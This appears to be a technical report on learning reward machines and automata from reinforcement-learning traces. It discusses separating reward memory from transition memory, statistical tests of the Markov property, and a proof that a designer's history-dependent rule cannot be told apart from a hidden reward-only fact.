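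To extract the automaton, the procedure labels each move with the position it reaches. Moves that start from the same pair and have the same label must lead to the same stage of the task, so the procedure merges any stages that break this rule, a step called Cone Lumping. In experiments, the full method recovered automata with three to five states in grids of up to 5 by 5 squares.

Like Hyde and Santos, Abate and colleagues assume that the hidden part never affects movement. But one of their motivating examples is a room that the agent can enter only with a key, and if the agent's observations omit the key, its movement depends on something hidden. The fitting step does not enforce the assumption. It starts with every transition between stages possible, so spare stages of the supposed task could end up recording whether the agent has the key.

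A final step would probably remove this memory. For each label, the procedure merges the stages that the label separates, and it removes the label if the smaller automaton still correctly classifies every recorded sequence as rewarded or unrewarded. Suppose the reward is for entering the locked room. The agent can enter only when it has the key, so the room's label is enough to predict the reward, and the procedure removes the key from the automaton. But if the key opens a box in a room that anyone can enter, and the reward is for what is inside the box, an automaton without the key would misclassify some sequences. The procedure would then keep the key, even if the designer cared only about the contents of the box.

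Under this extraction, a label counts as part of the task if the rewards cannot be explained without it. This test can filter out memory that only helps predict movement, but it cannot distinguish a designer's rule from an unseen fact that affects the reward.

Abate and colleagues also prove that if the agent must always cross one label just before reaching another, nobody can tell from the rewards whether the first label matters. Suppose a carpet covers every approach to the stairs and the agent earns a reward for climbing them. "Reach the stairs" and "cross the carpet, then reach the stairs" then predict the same data. So, in general, nobody can verify that a learned automaton is the true one, even with full knowledge of the environment and of the combined model. This weakens the paper's suggestion that a person could inspect the automaton to confirm that the task is not misspecified, although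 someone who knew what they wanted could still spot an obvious error.

Abate and colleagues break such ties by choosing the automaton that uses the fewest labels. That removes the carpet, which they regard as environmental bias. Parac and colleagues regard a similar omission as a failure. In their example, the robot can reach the office only after visiting the coffee machine, and a method that seeks a small automaton drops the coffee step "despite it being necessary". But if the designer only wants the robot in the office, the step is necessary because of the building and does not belong in the goal. A preference for small automata drops the step whether or not the designer wants coffee, although doing so is a mistake only if the designer does.

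### Extra states from noise

So far, the same history has always produced the same reward. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, show what happens when it doesn't. In their mining task, an agent finds equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a market. Selling the two ores earns average rewards of 1 and 1.1, but the reward for each sale can vary by 0.2 either way because of the ore's purity and the market price.

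Suppose one sale gives a reward of 0.95 and another gives 1.04, after trips that differ only by a detour across an empty square. A method that must match rewards exactly can only use the detour to distinguish the two sales, so it adds a state that records the detour, as though the designer gave extra reward for it. As sales add more reward values, the method treats more accidental differences between trips as triggers for them. If two identical trips give different rewards, no deterministic machine can fit both, however many states it has.

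Purity and price are also facts about the world that the agent cannot see. In this example, noise is a form of partial observability in which no earlier event reveals the hidden fact. A state that records the detour therefore neither reflects the designer's intent nor helps make up for the unseen price, because the detour carries no information about it.

Corazza and colleagues assume a known limit *ε* on the noise. Their machine gives each transition an average reward *μ*, and an observed reward *r* is consistent with it if |*r* − *μ*| ≤ *ε*. The search again looks for the smallest machine that fits. In the mining task, this method reached the best policy faster than one that averaged repeated trials. An earlier method designed for exact rewards kept building larger machines until it ran out of time.

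The tolerance can also hide a real difference between rewards. Corazza and colleagues give the example of one reward that varies between 0.1 and 0.2 and another that varies between 0 and 1. Their averages are 0.15 and 0.5, but a tolerance wide enough for the second also covers the first, so the search may treat them as the same. The method's guarantee excludes such cases. The learned automaton could therefore miss a designer's history-dependent preference if rewards after one history are much noisier than rewards after another.

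Noisy labels cause a similar problem. Parac and colleagues point out that a machine built to explain every noisy trace would overfit the sensor errors. Their method instead penalizes a machine for each example it fails to explain and for its size. When the penalties for unexplained examples were low, the learned machines were too simple to complete the coffee-and-mail task reliably. Higher penalties worked better but gave more variable results. The learned machine's memory therefore depends partly on the penalty the researchers choose.

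In one experiment, the sensors for coffee, the office and the decorations were all unreliable, and the learned machine outperformed a handwritten one that described the coffee task perfectly. False detections could gradually push the handwritten machine's estimate towards "task complete" and end the run too early. The learned machine had a different structure that slowed this drift. Allowing for the faulty sensors made it better for the agent but a less faithful description of what the designer had asked for.

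## Can memory for rewards be separated from memory for what happens next?

An automaton fitted to rewards stores any hidden fact that changes a reward, whether or not the designer cares about it. Wu and colleagues try to separate memory for rewards from memory for what happens next by learning a reward machine and a transition machine from the same traces. This works in deterministic environments, where the same state and action always have the same result. But it sorts memory by what the agent has to predict, which doesn't show whether the designer wanted the reward to depend on that memory.

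### A key and a toilet

Their running example has a corridor and three rooms. The agent senses only which of these four areas it is in, and it can move in four directions or sit. The orange room holds a key, the cyan room has a toilet and stays locked until the agent has the key, and the lime-green room has a sofa. Sitting on the sofa earns a reward of 1 if the agent has already been to the toilet. If it sits down before then, the episode ends with no reward.

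An agent in the corridor therefore can't tell from its observation whether moving up will take it into the cyan room or leave it where it is. In the lime-green room, it can't tell whether sitting will earn the reward. Remembering the key is transition memory, and remembering the toilet visit is reward memory.

The smallest reward machine for this task has two states, one for before the toilet visit and one for after. It predicts every reward correctly, but an agent that relied on it would not know whether it still had to fetch the key. Toro Icarte and colleagues faced the same problem in the cookie domain and chose a single, larger machine. Wu and colleagues keep the small reward machine and record the key in a transition machine, which also has two states.

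Both machines change state as they read labels, and both produce an output from their state, the present observation *o* and the action *a*. The reward machine's output, δ_R(*u*, *o*, *a*), is a reward. The transition machine's output, δ_T(*q*, *o*, *a*), is the next observation. Wu and colleagues call a machine resolvent if its output is correct after every feasible history, for every action the agent could then take:

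δ_R(*u*, *o*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*)

δ_T(*q*, *o*, *a*) = *Z*(*P*(*s*, *a*))

Here *s* is the true environment state, *R* gives the reward, *P* gives the next state, and *Z* gives what the agent observes there. Toro Icarte and colleagues' definition of a perfect machine combines both predictions in one equation. With two equations, a program can search for the smallest machine that satisfies each one, and the agent then acts on *o*, *u* and *q* together.

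### Merging states

The learning algorithm adapts RPNI, a method from 1992 for learning automata from examples. Before it starts, the program deletes observation-action pairs that always have the same output, because they cannot help to tell states apart. It also deletes labels that someone knows in advance never change the machine's state, such as "no event". It then follows these steps, once for each machine:

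1. Build a tree with a separate state for every sequence of labels in the traces, and record the outputs seen at each state.
2. Accept the start state, and treat the states one label away from it as candidates.
3. Compare a candidate with each accepted state. Merge the two if their recorded outputs never conflict, and if the same is true of all the later states that the merge would force together.
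4. If the candidate conflicts with every accepted state, accept it as a new state.
5. Add the states one label further on as candidates, and repeat until none remain.

In the key and toilet example, three label sequences are enough to show how the two machines come apart:

| Labels so far | Moving up from the corridor leads to | Sitting on the sofa earns | Transition machine | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
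| none | corridor | 0 | *q*₀ | *u*₀ |
| key | cyan room | 0 | *q*₁ | *u*₀ |
| key, toilet | cyan room | 1 | *q*₁ | *u*₁ |

For the transition machine, the program accepts the "key" state as new because moving up has a different result there than in the start state. It then merges the "key, toilet" state with the "key" state because the two are consistent. For the reward machine, the program merges the "key" state with the start state because sitting earns 0 in both, and only the toilet visit produces a new state.

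Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure returns the smallest resolvent machine if the traces are "structure complete", meaning that they reach every state of the true machine and use every transition. For any two histories that lead to different states, the traces must also contain an observation and action that produce different outputs after each history. This condition is demanding, but Wu and colleagues note that the algorithm needs only enough evidence to prevent wrong merges.

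### A locked door that looks like part of the task

Learning two machines is not enough by itself, because hidden facts about the environment can also affect rewards. In a variation on the example, the agent earns its reward simply for entering the cyan room:

| Past | Observation and action | Next observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | corridor, up | corridor | 0 |
| key | corridor, up | cyan room | 1 |

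The same observation and action earn different rewards only because the door's unobserved state differs. A reward machine needs two states to capture this, so someone reading it might wrongly conclude that the task is to fetch the key and then enter the room.

Wu and colleagues address this with a method called observation supplement. The program first learns the transition machine and attaches its state to every observation in the traces, then learns the reward machine from these expanded observations. "Corridor without key" and "corridor with key" are now different observations, each with its own reward for moving up, so a one-state reward machine is enough. Wu and colleagues prove that if the transition machine is resolvent, the expanded observations and the action fully determine what the agent will observe next.

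The problem arises here partly because Wu and colleagues' reward function does not use the next observation. Hyde and Santos's method does, so it would not need a supplement here.

### How much the supplement helped

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues generated a 25 by 25 grid with five labelled positions. A hidden transition machine with seven states decided which of these positions the agent could enter, and a hidden reward machine with three states set the rewards there. A randomly acting agent produced the traces, which averaged 225 steps. The table gives the size of the learned reward machine and the total running time:

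| Version | 1,000 traces | 10,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| With the supplement | 2 states, 412 seconds | 2 states, 4,175 seconds |
| Without the supplement | 218 states, 26,977 seconds | 15 states, 4,253 seconds |

The transition machine had the correct seven states in all four cases. The 15 states are about what one would expect from a reward machine that also has to track the environment, since 7 × 2 = 14. The 218 states probably result from too little data. With few traces, the program makes some wrong merges early on because no trace contradicts them. These merges can then cause conflicts elsewhere, which the program resolves by adding states.

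The supplement clearly removed a lot of memory that belonged to the environment, but it may also have removed some that belonged to the reward, because the true reward machine had three states and the learned one had two. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference, and their text says the machine grows from 3 states to 15 without the supplement, although their table lists 2 rather than 3. The missing state may be the terminal one, since an episode that ends there has no later rewards to predict. But the same five labels drove both hidden machines, so the transition machine's state could also have carried information that the true reward machine stored in its own state. An agent using the learned machines reached the optimal policy, which fits either explanation.

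Prior knowledge also mattered a lot. When the program was not told which labels never change the state, it took about 18 hours on the 10,000 traces and found an eighth transition state. On the 1,000 traces, it passed 250 states and was still running after 48 hours.

Wu and colleagues compared their running times with those of Hyde and Santos's integer program and Abate and colleagues' hidden Markov method, on smaller grids:

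| Grid | Wu and colleagues | Integer program | Hidden Markov method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 1.3 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 104 seconds |
| 4 by 4 | 3.9 seconds | about 5,500 seconds | over 6,000 seconds |
| 5 by 5 | 56.1 seconds | timed out | timed out |

The gain in speed is large, though Hyde and Santos designed their method to work without the labels that Wu and colleagues rely on. The comparison also provides little evidence about separating the two kinds of memory. Its tasks all give a single reward at the end of a series of stages, because the hidden Markov method cannot handle anything else.

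### What the reward machine's memory means

Wu and colleagues' formal model defines the environment state as the agent's area plus two yes-or-no facts, whether it has the key and whether it has been to the toilet. The reward then depends only on the present state and action. On this definition, the toilet visit is one more fact that the agent's sensors miss, and the reward machine's memory of it is compensating memory. The model therefore does not support reading the transition machine as a description of the world and the reward machine as a description of what the designer wants.

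As with washing hands before a meal, the right description depends on what the designer wants. A designer who wants the agent to be comfortable on the sofa cares whether its bladder is empty, which is part of the environment's state. Another designer might care about the bathroom visit itself, like a parent who insists that everyone goes before the film starts. The traces and both machines would be the same in either case.

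Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, propose a division closer to the one that matters here. They suggest that memory has two main sources, partial observation and the structure of the task, and leave the relation between them to future work. Their own method assumes that the environment state is fully visible, so any memory it finds must come from the task. Their division cuts across the one between rewards and transitions:

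| | Unseen fact about the world | Designer's wish about the past |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict the reward | whether the robot is carrying coffee | whether the robot has visited A, B and C |
| Helps to predict the next observation | whether the agent has the key | whether a light at D will turn green for a completed patrol |

The memory needed for a designer's goal can end up in the transition machine. Suppose the building's manager installs a light that turns green whenever the robot reaches D after visiting A, B and C in order. The robot can see the light, so predicting its next observation now requires memory of the patrol, and the transition machine needs four states. After the supplement, the reward machine needs only one state, even though the manager still wants the rooms visited in order.

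The supplement generally assigns any memory needed for both predictions to the environment, because the program learns the transition machine first. If it learned the reward machine first in the locked-door example, and attached that machine's state to the observations, the reward machine would have two states and the transition machine one. Starting with the environment is a sensible default, because a door that keeps the agent out already explains why it earns nothing, but it is an assumption that the traces do not test.

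The assumption can hide part of what the designer wants. Suppose the designer wants the agent to fetch the key before entering the cyan room, perhaps because collecting a key means signing a register. As with the carpet in front of the stairs, the agent can't earn the reward without the key, so the reward machine has one state whether or not the designer cares about the key. To find out whether the designer cares, someone would have to leave the door open and see whether entering without the key still earned the reward.

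The size of the reward machine can understate the evidence in the traces. Suppose the key still opens the cyan room, but the designer rewards sitting on the sofa only if the agent has fetched the key. The agent can enter the lime-green room without the key, so the lock does not explain the difference in reward. The supplement still reduces the reward machine to one state, because the transition machine already records whether the agent has fetched the key. The dependence on the key is now in the reward function, which gives 0 for sitting in *q*₀ and 1 for sitting in *q*₁. Counting states would miss this, so it would be better to check whether the reward differs between transition-machine states when the observation, action and next observation are the same. Even then, the difference could come from an unseen fact, as it did with the key that opens a box.

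### Measuring the two kinds side by side

Another way to avoid favouring the environment is to measure each kind of memory on the original observations. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a task's reward memory length as the smallest number of recent steps that predicts the expected reward as well as the whole history does. The transition memory length is the corresponding number for predicting the next observation. Memory that serves both purposes therefore counts towards both lengths. The paper proves that some optimal policy needs no more memory than the larger of the two.

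The best policy may need much less memory than predicting reward does. Ni and colleagues consider simulated robot tasks in which each step's reward depends only on that step, but the agent receives the total at the end of the episode. Predicting that total requires memory of the whole episode, whereas the best policy needs only the present observation. Reward prediction requires memory here because the reward is delayed, and the designer has no goal about the order of events.

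These lengths count steps, so they don't suit some tasks that automata handle easily. An agent can wander for any length of time after fetching the key, so no fixed number of recent steps is always enough, but two machine states are. Ni and colleagues also worked out the lengths by hand from the task definitions, but someone who has only traces needs a statistical method.

### Testing for memory in random environments

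State merging treats any difference in output as a sign of different states, so it fails when outcomes are random. In the cookie domain, an agent that presses the button and walks to the green room finds a cookie there half the time. No deterministic transition machine can predict both outcomes from the same history, and Wu and colleagues' procedure for building the tree would overwrite one with the other. They suggest using probabilistic automata in future. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) contrasts reward machines with one such model, the regular decision process, in which the environment's dynamics depend on history.

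A more modest aim is to find out whether any memory is needed. In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed what they believe is the first valid statistical test of the Markov property for sequential decisions. Its null hypothesis is that the past does not help predict the next observation once the present observation and action are known.

The test trains two predictors. The forward one predicts the next observation from the present observation and action, and the backward one uses the same information to guess the previous observation and action. If the present is Markov, their errors should be unrelated:

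E[(*g*(*O*ₜ₊₁) − *ĝ*(*O*ₜ, *A*ₜ)) × (*h*(*O*ₜ₋₁, *A*ₜ₋₁) − *ĥ*(*O*ₜ, *A*ₜ))] = 0

E is the average over the data, *g* and *h* are functions that turn observations and actions into numbers, and *ĝ* and *ĥ* are the predictions. With the locked door, for example, an agent that has just come from the orange room gets into the cyan room more often than the forward predictor estimates. The two errors rise and fall together, so the average is not zero.

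Shi and colleagues repeat the calculation for many choices of *g* and *h* and for longer time gaps. They compare the largest result with a threshold obtained by simulation. The average should be zero if either predictor is accurate, which protects the test against moderate errors in both. The method assumes that the behaviour policy is fixed and depends only on the present observation.

If the test rejects the Markov property, the procedure adds the previous step to the description of the present and tests again. Shi and colleagues applied this to eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes, recording blood glucose, food and exercise each hour, with insulin doses as the actions. The test rejected descriptions covering one, two and three hours, but not the one covering four. Of the policies they estimated using ten different lengths of data, the one that used four hours also had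 the best estimated results.

In this case, the reward depends only on the next hour's blood glucose, which is itself an observation. It is therefore fairly clear that any reward memory comes from the difficulty of predicting glucose, presumably because earlier food and insulin are still acting in the body. This is the locked-door example with random outcomes, and we can't infer from it whether a doctor cares how a patient reached a given glucose level.

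If the test still rejects the Markov property after many added steps, the procedure classifies the environment as partially observable. Shi and colleagues checked this on a standard problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and listening reveals its correct location 70% of the time. At a 10% significance level, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the simulations in almost every setting. When they added the tiger's true location to the observations, rejections fell to about the rate expected by chance.

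Shi and colleagues' method requires the observations to determine the reward, and if they do not, it treats the reward as part of the next observation. A patrolling robot can take any number of steps between stops, so the method's test should reject every history length as too short, given enough data. The method would then report partial observability, which would be wrong if the robot's sensors missed nothing.

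### Testing rewards and observations separately

A later version of the test offers a way to split the question. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series*, reanalysed the diabetes data and tested whether history helps to predict glucose, food and exercise. They left insulin out of the predicted variables because patients choose their own doses, but kept it among the variables used to make the predictions. The same device would allow separate tests for the next observation and for the reward, although Zhou and colleagues do not use it that way. With enough data, one would expect these answers to whether history improves the prediction:

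| Task | Next observation | Reward | Reward, when the next observation is also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the locked room | yes | yes | no |
| Fetch the key, then sit on the sofa | yes | yes | yes |
| Bring coffee to the office | no | yes | yes |
| Patrol A, B, C and D | no | yes | yes |

The last column identifies cases where a change in what the agent can see explains the reward. It would therefore do some of what observation supplement does, without requiring an automaton or a deterministic environment. The coffee and patrol tasks still have identical rows, although the memory makes up for unseen state in one and is part of the goal in the other.

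The tests also differ in reliability. Zhou and colleagues simulated data in which exactly three past steps mattered, and tested at a 5% significance level. With series of 1,000 steps, an adapted version of the 2020 test wrongly rejected the three-step description in 76% of simulations for one model, against 4% for their own test. The older test was not designed for single time series, so this result may exaggerate its problems in reinforcement learning. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless considers the newer test's results more reliable. Both tests give four hours for the diabetes data.

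Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the newer test can also miss some kinds of dependence altogether. A version that would detect all of them takes more computation and was less sensitive in their trials. Both tests were developed for data whose statistical behaviour stays constant over time, although Shi and colleagues say theirs is also valid when it doesn't. *Inference for Functional Data under Markov Constraints* (2026) describes a test for data whose statistical behaviour changes over time, with theory for Gaussian processes. This test greatly reduces the number of comparisons required.

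*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score from 0 to 1. One model predicts the next observation from the present observation and action, and the score reflects how much a simpler model can reduce the remaining error using the two previous steps. The score doesn't use rewards, so it measures only transition memory. Mysore tested it on 16 combinations of simulated environment and learning algorithm, adding sensor noise that carried over from one step to the next. As the noise carried over more strongly, the score rose in seven combinations but fell in eight, apparently because the first model had already learned the pattern in the noise.

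In a separate experiment, Mysore hid the velocities in a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An ordinary policy then averaged a reward of 43 out of a possible 500, while one that also received the two previous observations reached 500, so the missing information mattered. The score was 0.42 on traces from a trained agent but only 0.002 on traces from an agent acting at random. Both agents had the same sensors, so a low score may reflect how the agent behaved during recording.

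## Can unlimited traces tell a designer's rule from a hidden fact that affects only reward?

No test described so far distinguishes the coffee task from the patrol task, and more traces would not help. If a hidden fact affects only the reward, a designer's rule about the past can produce exactly the same traces with the same probabilities. The proof is original to this report, although several papers contain parts of it.

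### Two models of the same traces

In model A, the observation *o* is the whole environment state, and the next observation has probability *p*(*o′* | *o*, *a*). The designer's rule depends on the past through an automaton state *u*, which starts at *u*₀ and becomes *δ*(*u*, *o*, *a*, *o′*) after each step. The reward has probability *ρ*(*r* | *u*, *o*, *a*, *o′*). The patrol is an example, with *u* recording which stops the robot has made.

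In model B, the environment state is a pair (*o*, *w*), where *w* is a physical fact that the agent can't sense. Like *u* in model A, *w* starts at *u*₀, changes by *δ*, and determines the reward in the same way. The reward is therefore Markov in the pair, and the designer's rule doesn't refer to the past. The coffee task is an example if *w* is the contents of the robot's tray.

In both models the agent picks action *a* with probability *π*(*a* | *h*), where *h* is everything recorded so far. The policy can have its own memory, explore at random or change as the agent learns.

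### The proof

Write *μ*(*o*₀) for the probability of the first observation. Under model A, the probability of a whole trace is

*P*_A = *μ*(*o*₀) ∏ₜ *π*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) · *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) · *ρ*(*r*ₜ | *u*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

The recorded observations and actions fix every *u*ₜ, so there is nothing to sum over. Under model B, a trace could in principle come from many different sequences of the hidden fact, and we have to add up their probabilities:

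*P*_B = Σ *μ*(*o*₀) · I(*w*₀ = *u*₀) ∏ₜ *π*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) · *p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) · I(*w*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*(*w*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)) · *ρ*(*r*ₜ | *w*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

The sum runs over all sequences *w*₀, *w*₁ and so on, and I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The factors for the first observation, the actions and the later observations are the same in both formulas. The I factors rule out every hidden sequence except the one that starts at *u*₀ and follows *δ*, which is the sequence *u*₀, *u*₁, … from model A. With *w*ₜ = *u*ₜ, the reward factors are the same too. So *P*_A = *P*_B for every trace and every policy.

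So any automaton learned from the traces, and any statistic computed from them, has the same distribution under both models. Better exploration doesn't help, because the factor for the agent's actions is the same in both formulas. This includes methods like Gaon and Brafman's, in which the agent tries out chosen sequences. The argument doesn't apply to actions chosen by someone who can see into the tray, because their choices would depend on something the traces leave out.

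### One trace under both models

Suppose a robot moves along three squares in a row: a coffee machine, a hallway and an office. It starts in the hallway and chooses left or right with equal probability. Each move works 90% of the time, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The run ends when the robot reaches the office. If it has been to the coffee machine, a person in the office presses a button that gives a reward of 1, but forgets one time in five. All other rewards are 0.

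| Step | Action and result | Probability of action | Probability of result | Reward | Probability of reward | State before the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, to the coffee machine | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | *u*₀ |
| 2 | right, but stays put | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | *u*₁ |
| 3 | right, to the hallway | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | *u*₁ |
| 4 | right, to the office | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | *u*₁ |

Under model A, the probability of this trace is 0.5⁴ × (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.003645. Under model B, the tray could be empty or full before each of the four steps, which gives 16 sequences. Only "empty, full, full, full" is possible, because the tray starts empty and fills at the coffee machine, so the trace's total probability under model B is also 0.003645.

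Someone who began with even odds between the two models would still have even odds after seeing this trace, or a million traces like it. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* proves more generally that if two models give every possible history the same likelihood, the odds between them never change. The paper's models have no separate reward, but the proof covers rewards because they can be recorded as part of the observation.

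The traces can still rule out other models. Suppose a third model has no memory and gives a reward of 1 on 40% of arrivals at the office. The last reward in the table then has a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.8, so this one trace doubles the odds in favour of memory. With enough data we would learn that the reward depends on a visit to the coffee machine, and how strongly, but not whether the visit matters because it fills a tray.

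### What published work already contains

The step from model A to model B is well known. Abate and colleagues take this step explicitly when they treat an environment combined with a task automaton as a partially observable process. They call two combined models observationally equivalent if every action sequence gives the same observation probabilities in both.

Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024) note in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* that any regular decision process can be rewritten as a partially observable one whose hidden part follows the automaton. Their formula for a single step multiplies a reward probability, an observation probability and an indicator for the automaton's update, much like the formula for model B. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), the process that combines the environment and the reward machine is fully observable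 if the agent can see the machine's state and partially observable otherwise. The agent in that paper loses track of the machine's state because it has no reliable labels.

These papers use the rewriting to apply algorithms or to describe what the agent can see. The conclusion about intent is this report's addition, and the papers' terms tend to obscure the question. For example, Hyde and Santos describe automata as representing the "hidden or historical features" of rewards, a phrase that covers both models.

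*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this case. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward. In its model, the agent sees a state with Markov transitions, while an unseen "reward-state" affects only the feedback. The reward-state can represent the state of a reward machine, a reader's changing mood as a language model writes, or progress in opening a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit. The same mathematics therefore describes both the reward machine, which could be a designer's rule, and a hidden fact about the lock.

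Their work also helps with hidden facts that change at random. Suppose the coffee machine fills the cup only 90% of the time. The trace then no longer fixes what is in the tray, so the proof above doesn't apply directly. But the past still fixes the probability of each reward. After one visit to the machine, an arrival at the office gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a designer's rule that gives the reward with that probability would fit the data equally well. In longer tasks, the rule might also have to depend on earlier rewards, and it might need more memory than a finite automaton has. Kausik and colleagues prove a related result about averages: replacing the hidden process with a function of the observed history doesn't change the expected total reward of any policy that acts on that history. It would be strange for a designer to make rewards random in this way,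 but that judgment relies on our knowledge of designers.

### What transitions can show and rewards can't

Evidence from transitions is more informative. If the observation were the whole environment state, the past could not improve predictions of the next observation, by the definition of a state. So if it does, some environment state is unseen. This holds whatever the designer wants and however the agent chose its actions, but it requires the environment to behave the same way throughout the recording. Otherwise, an early event could improve predictions just by showing how much time has passed.

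There may be a hidden fact even if the past never helps to predict the next observation, because a full tray need not change anything the robot senses. So when the past helps to predict only the reward, the reason could be either a designer's rule or a hidden fact.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) suggests a more realistic example, in which a care robot is rewarded for making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. A doctor might want this because of the drug level in the patient's blood, which the robot can't measure. The organiser of a drug trial might want it because the protocol requires one pill every eight hours, whatever the blood level. If the drug has no effect that the robot can see, the past helps to predict only the reward, and we can't tell from the traces whether the robot works for the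 doctor or the organiser.

Now suppose the drug makes the patient drowsy, and the robot can see this. The time of the last pill then helps to predict the robot's next observation as well as its reward, so we know that the robot is missing some fact about the patient. The trial organiser's robot would see the same drowsiness, though, so the drowsiness doesn't show that the drug level also explains the reward.

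The proof extends to this case if both models include the hidden drug level *w* and the probability of the next observation becomes *p*(*o′* | *o*, *w*, *a*). In one model the reward depends on *w*, and in the other it depends on a separate record *u* of when the patient last took a pill. If the drug level depends only on the time since the last pill, *u* and *w* always change together, so the reward factor can use either one. Every trace again has the same probability in both models. So evidence that an event changes the environment does not rule out that the designer also cares about the event itself. Traces can distinguish the two models only if they include something else that changes the drug level, such as an injection from a nurse.

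Economists face a similar problem and can sometimes solve it. A shopper who keeps buying the same brand may have formed a habit or have liked that brand all along. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) calls the first "true dynamics" and the second "spurious dynamics". *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) assumes that each shopper's hidden taste stays the same over time and measures how much habits and switching costs contribute to repeated purchases.

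That restriction matters a lot. If only a fixed taste mattered, and prices didn't change, a shopper who bought two packs of brand X and two of brand Y would be as likely to buy them in the order XXYY as XYXY. A habit would make XXYY more likely. The same restriction would help with the coffee robot. If nothing unseen could change during a run, a reward that became available only after a visit to the coffee machine could not be due to the contents of the tray. But no one would assume that about a robot that fetches things. Model B also lets the hidden fact change at exactly the events that change the designer's record.

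### Would a preference for simplicity settle it?

When two explanations fit the data equally well, people usually choose the simpler one. There are two natural ways to do that here, and they give opposite answers. For the robot on three squares, the sizes are:

| What we count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| States in the designer's rule | 2 | 1 |
| States in the world | 3 | 6 |
| Combined states of world and rule | 6 | 6 |

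(The six states include an empty tray at the coffee machine, which never occurs.)

One proposal is to prefer the smaller automaton, but this can't show whether the automaton's memory represents the designer's rule or a hidden fact. The traces are the same under both models, so a search for the smallest automaton that predicts the rewards returns the same two states either way. The search does show how much memory is needed, and preferring smaller automata helps when choosing what to learn from the traces because it removes states that record noise or irrelevant detours.

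To choose between the models, we would have to prefer the smaller rule, assuming that designers' wishes are simpler than the world. We would then choose Model B every time, even for the patrol, because we can relabel any memory in the rule as a hidden fact about the world.

The other proposal is to prefer the model with simpler dynamics. If the observation already predicts the next observation as well as possible, a hidden variable that never affects anything the agent senses looks unnecessary. We should not add hidden variables without a reason, but here the rewards are a reason. The person in the office can see whether there is coffee in the tray, and their reward passes some of that information on to the robot. Preferring the simpler dynamics assumes that the agent's sensors pick up everything the designer cares about. We would then always choose Model A and interpret the coffee task as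 a wish for robots that have visited a particular square.

A weaker version of this argument is more convincing. Physical facts usually have side effects. A full tray is heavier, so it might drain the battery faster or make the robot turn more slowly. Suppose 90% of the physical facts that could explain a reward would also affect something the robot senses, and a designer's rule never would. If we start from even odds and a very large set of traces shows no such effect, the probability of a physical explanation falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%.

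This doesn't contradict the proof, which compares model A with one particular version of model B, in which the hidden fact affects only the reward. The traces can rule out other versions, which makes a hidden fact less likely overall. But the 90% has to come from knowledge of trays and robots. If the figure were 20%, the probability of a physical explanation would fall only to about 44%. Once the traces have ruled out the other versions, more data can't change the odds.

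A more general measure of simplicity, such as the length of the shortest program that describes each model, does not obviously do better. The two programs would be almost the same, since one updates a variable called "record" and the other updates a variable called "tray" by the same rule. Which is shorter could depend on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach a similar conclusion about a different problem, splitting a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The same behaviour fits both a planner that pursues a reward and a planner that works against the negative of that reward, and the second pair is about as simple as the first. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest, such as a planner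 that ignores the reward combined with a reward that is always zero. They acknowledge that the result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. Their theorems are about a person's planning, not a designer's memory, so they don't cover the choice between models A and B. But both problems are difficult because the data show only the combined result of two parts, and a short program can change what each part contributes without changing that result.

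### If the best policies are the same, is there any difference?

An agent with the same sensors and actions could not do better by knowing which model is true. Each policy produces every trace with the same probability in both models, so it has the same expected reward in both, and the best policies are the same. Someone might argue for this reason that the distinction is empty.

Thiébaux and colleagues state a closely related result that goes back to Bacchus and colleagues. If we expand a process's states to include the relevant history, any policy for the expanded process has the same value as the matching history-dependent policy in the original. If all we want is a good policy, we can use whichever version is easier to solve.

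Under some definitions, models A and B are the same process. Ni and colleagues, for example, define a partially observable process using only the probabilities of rewards and observations given the history. They leave out the set of environment states because they assume it is unknown.

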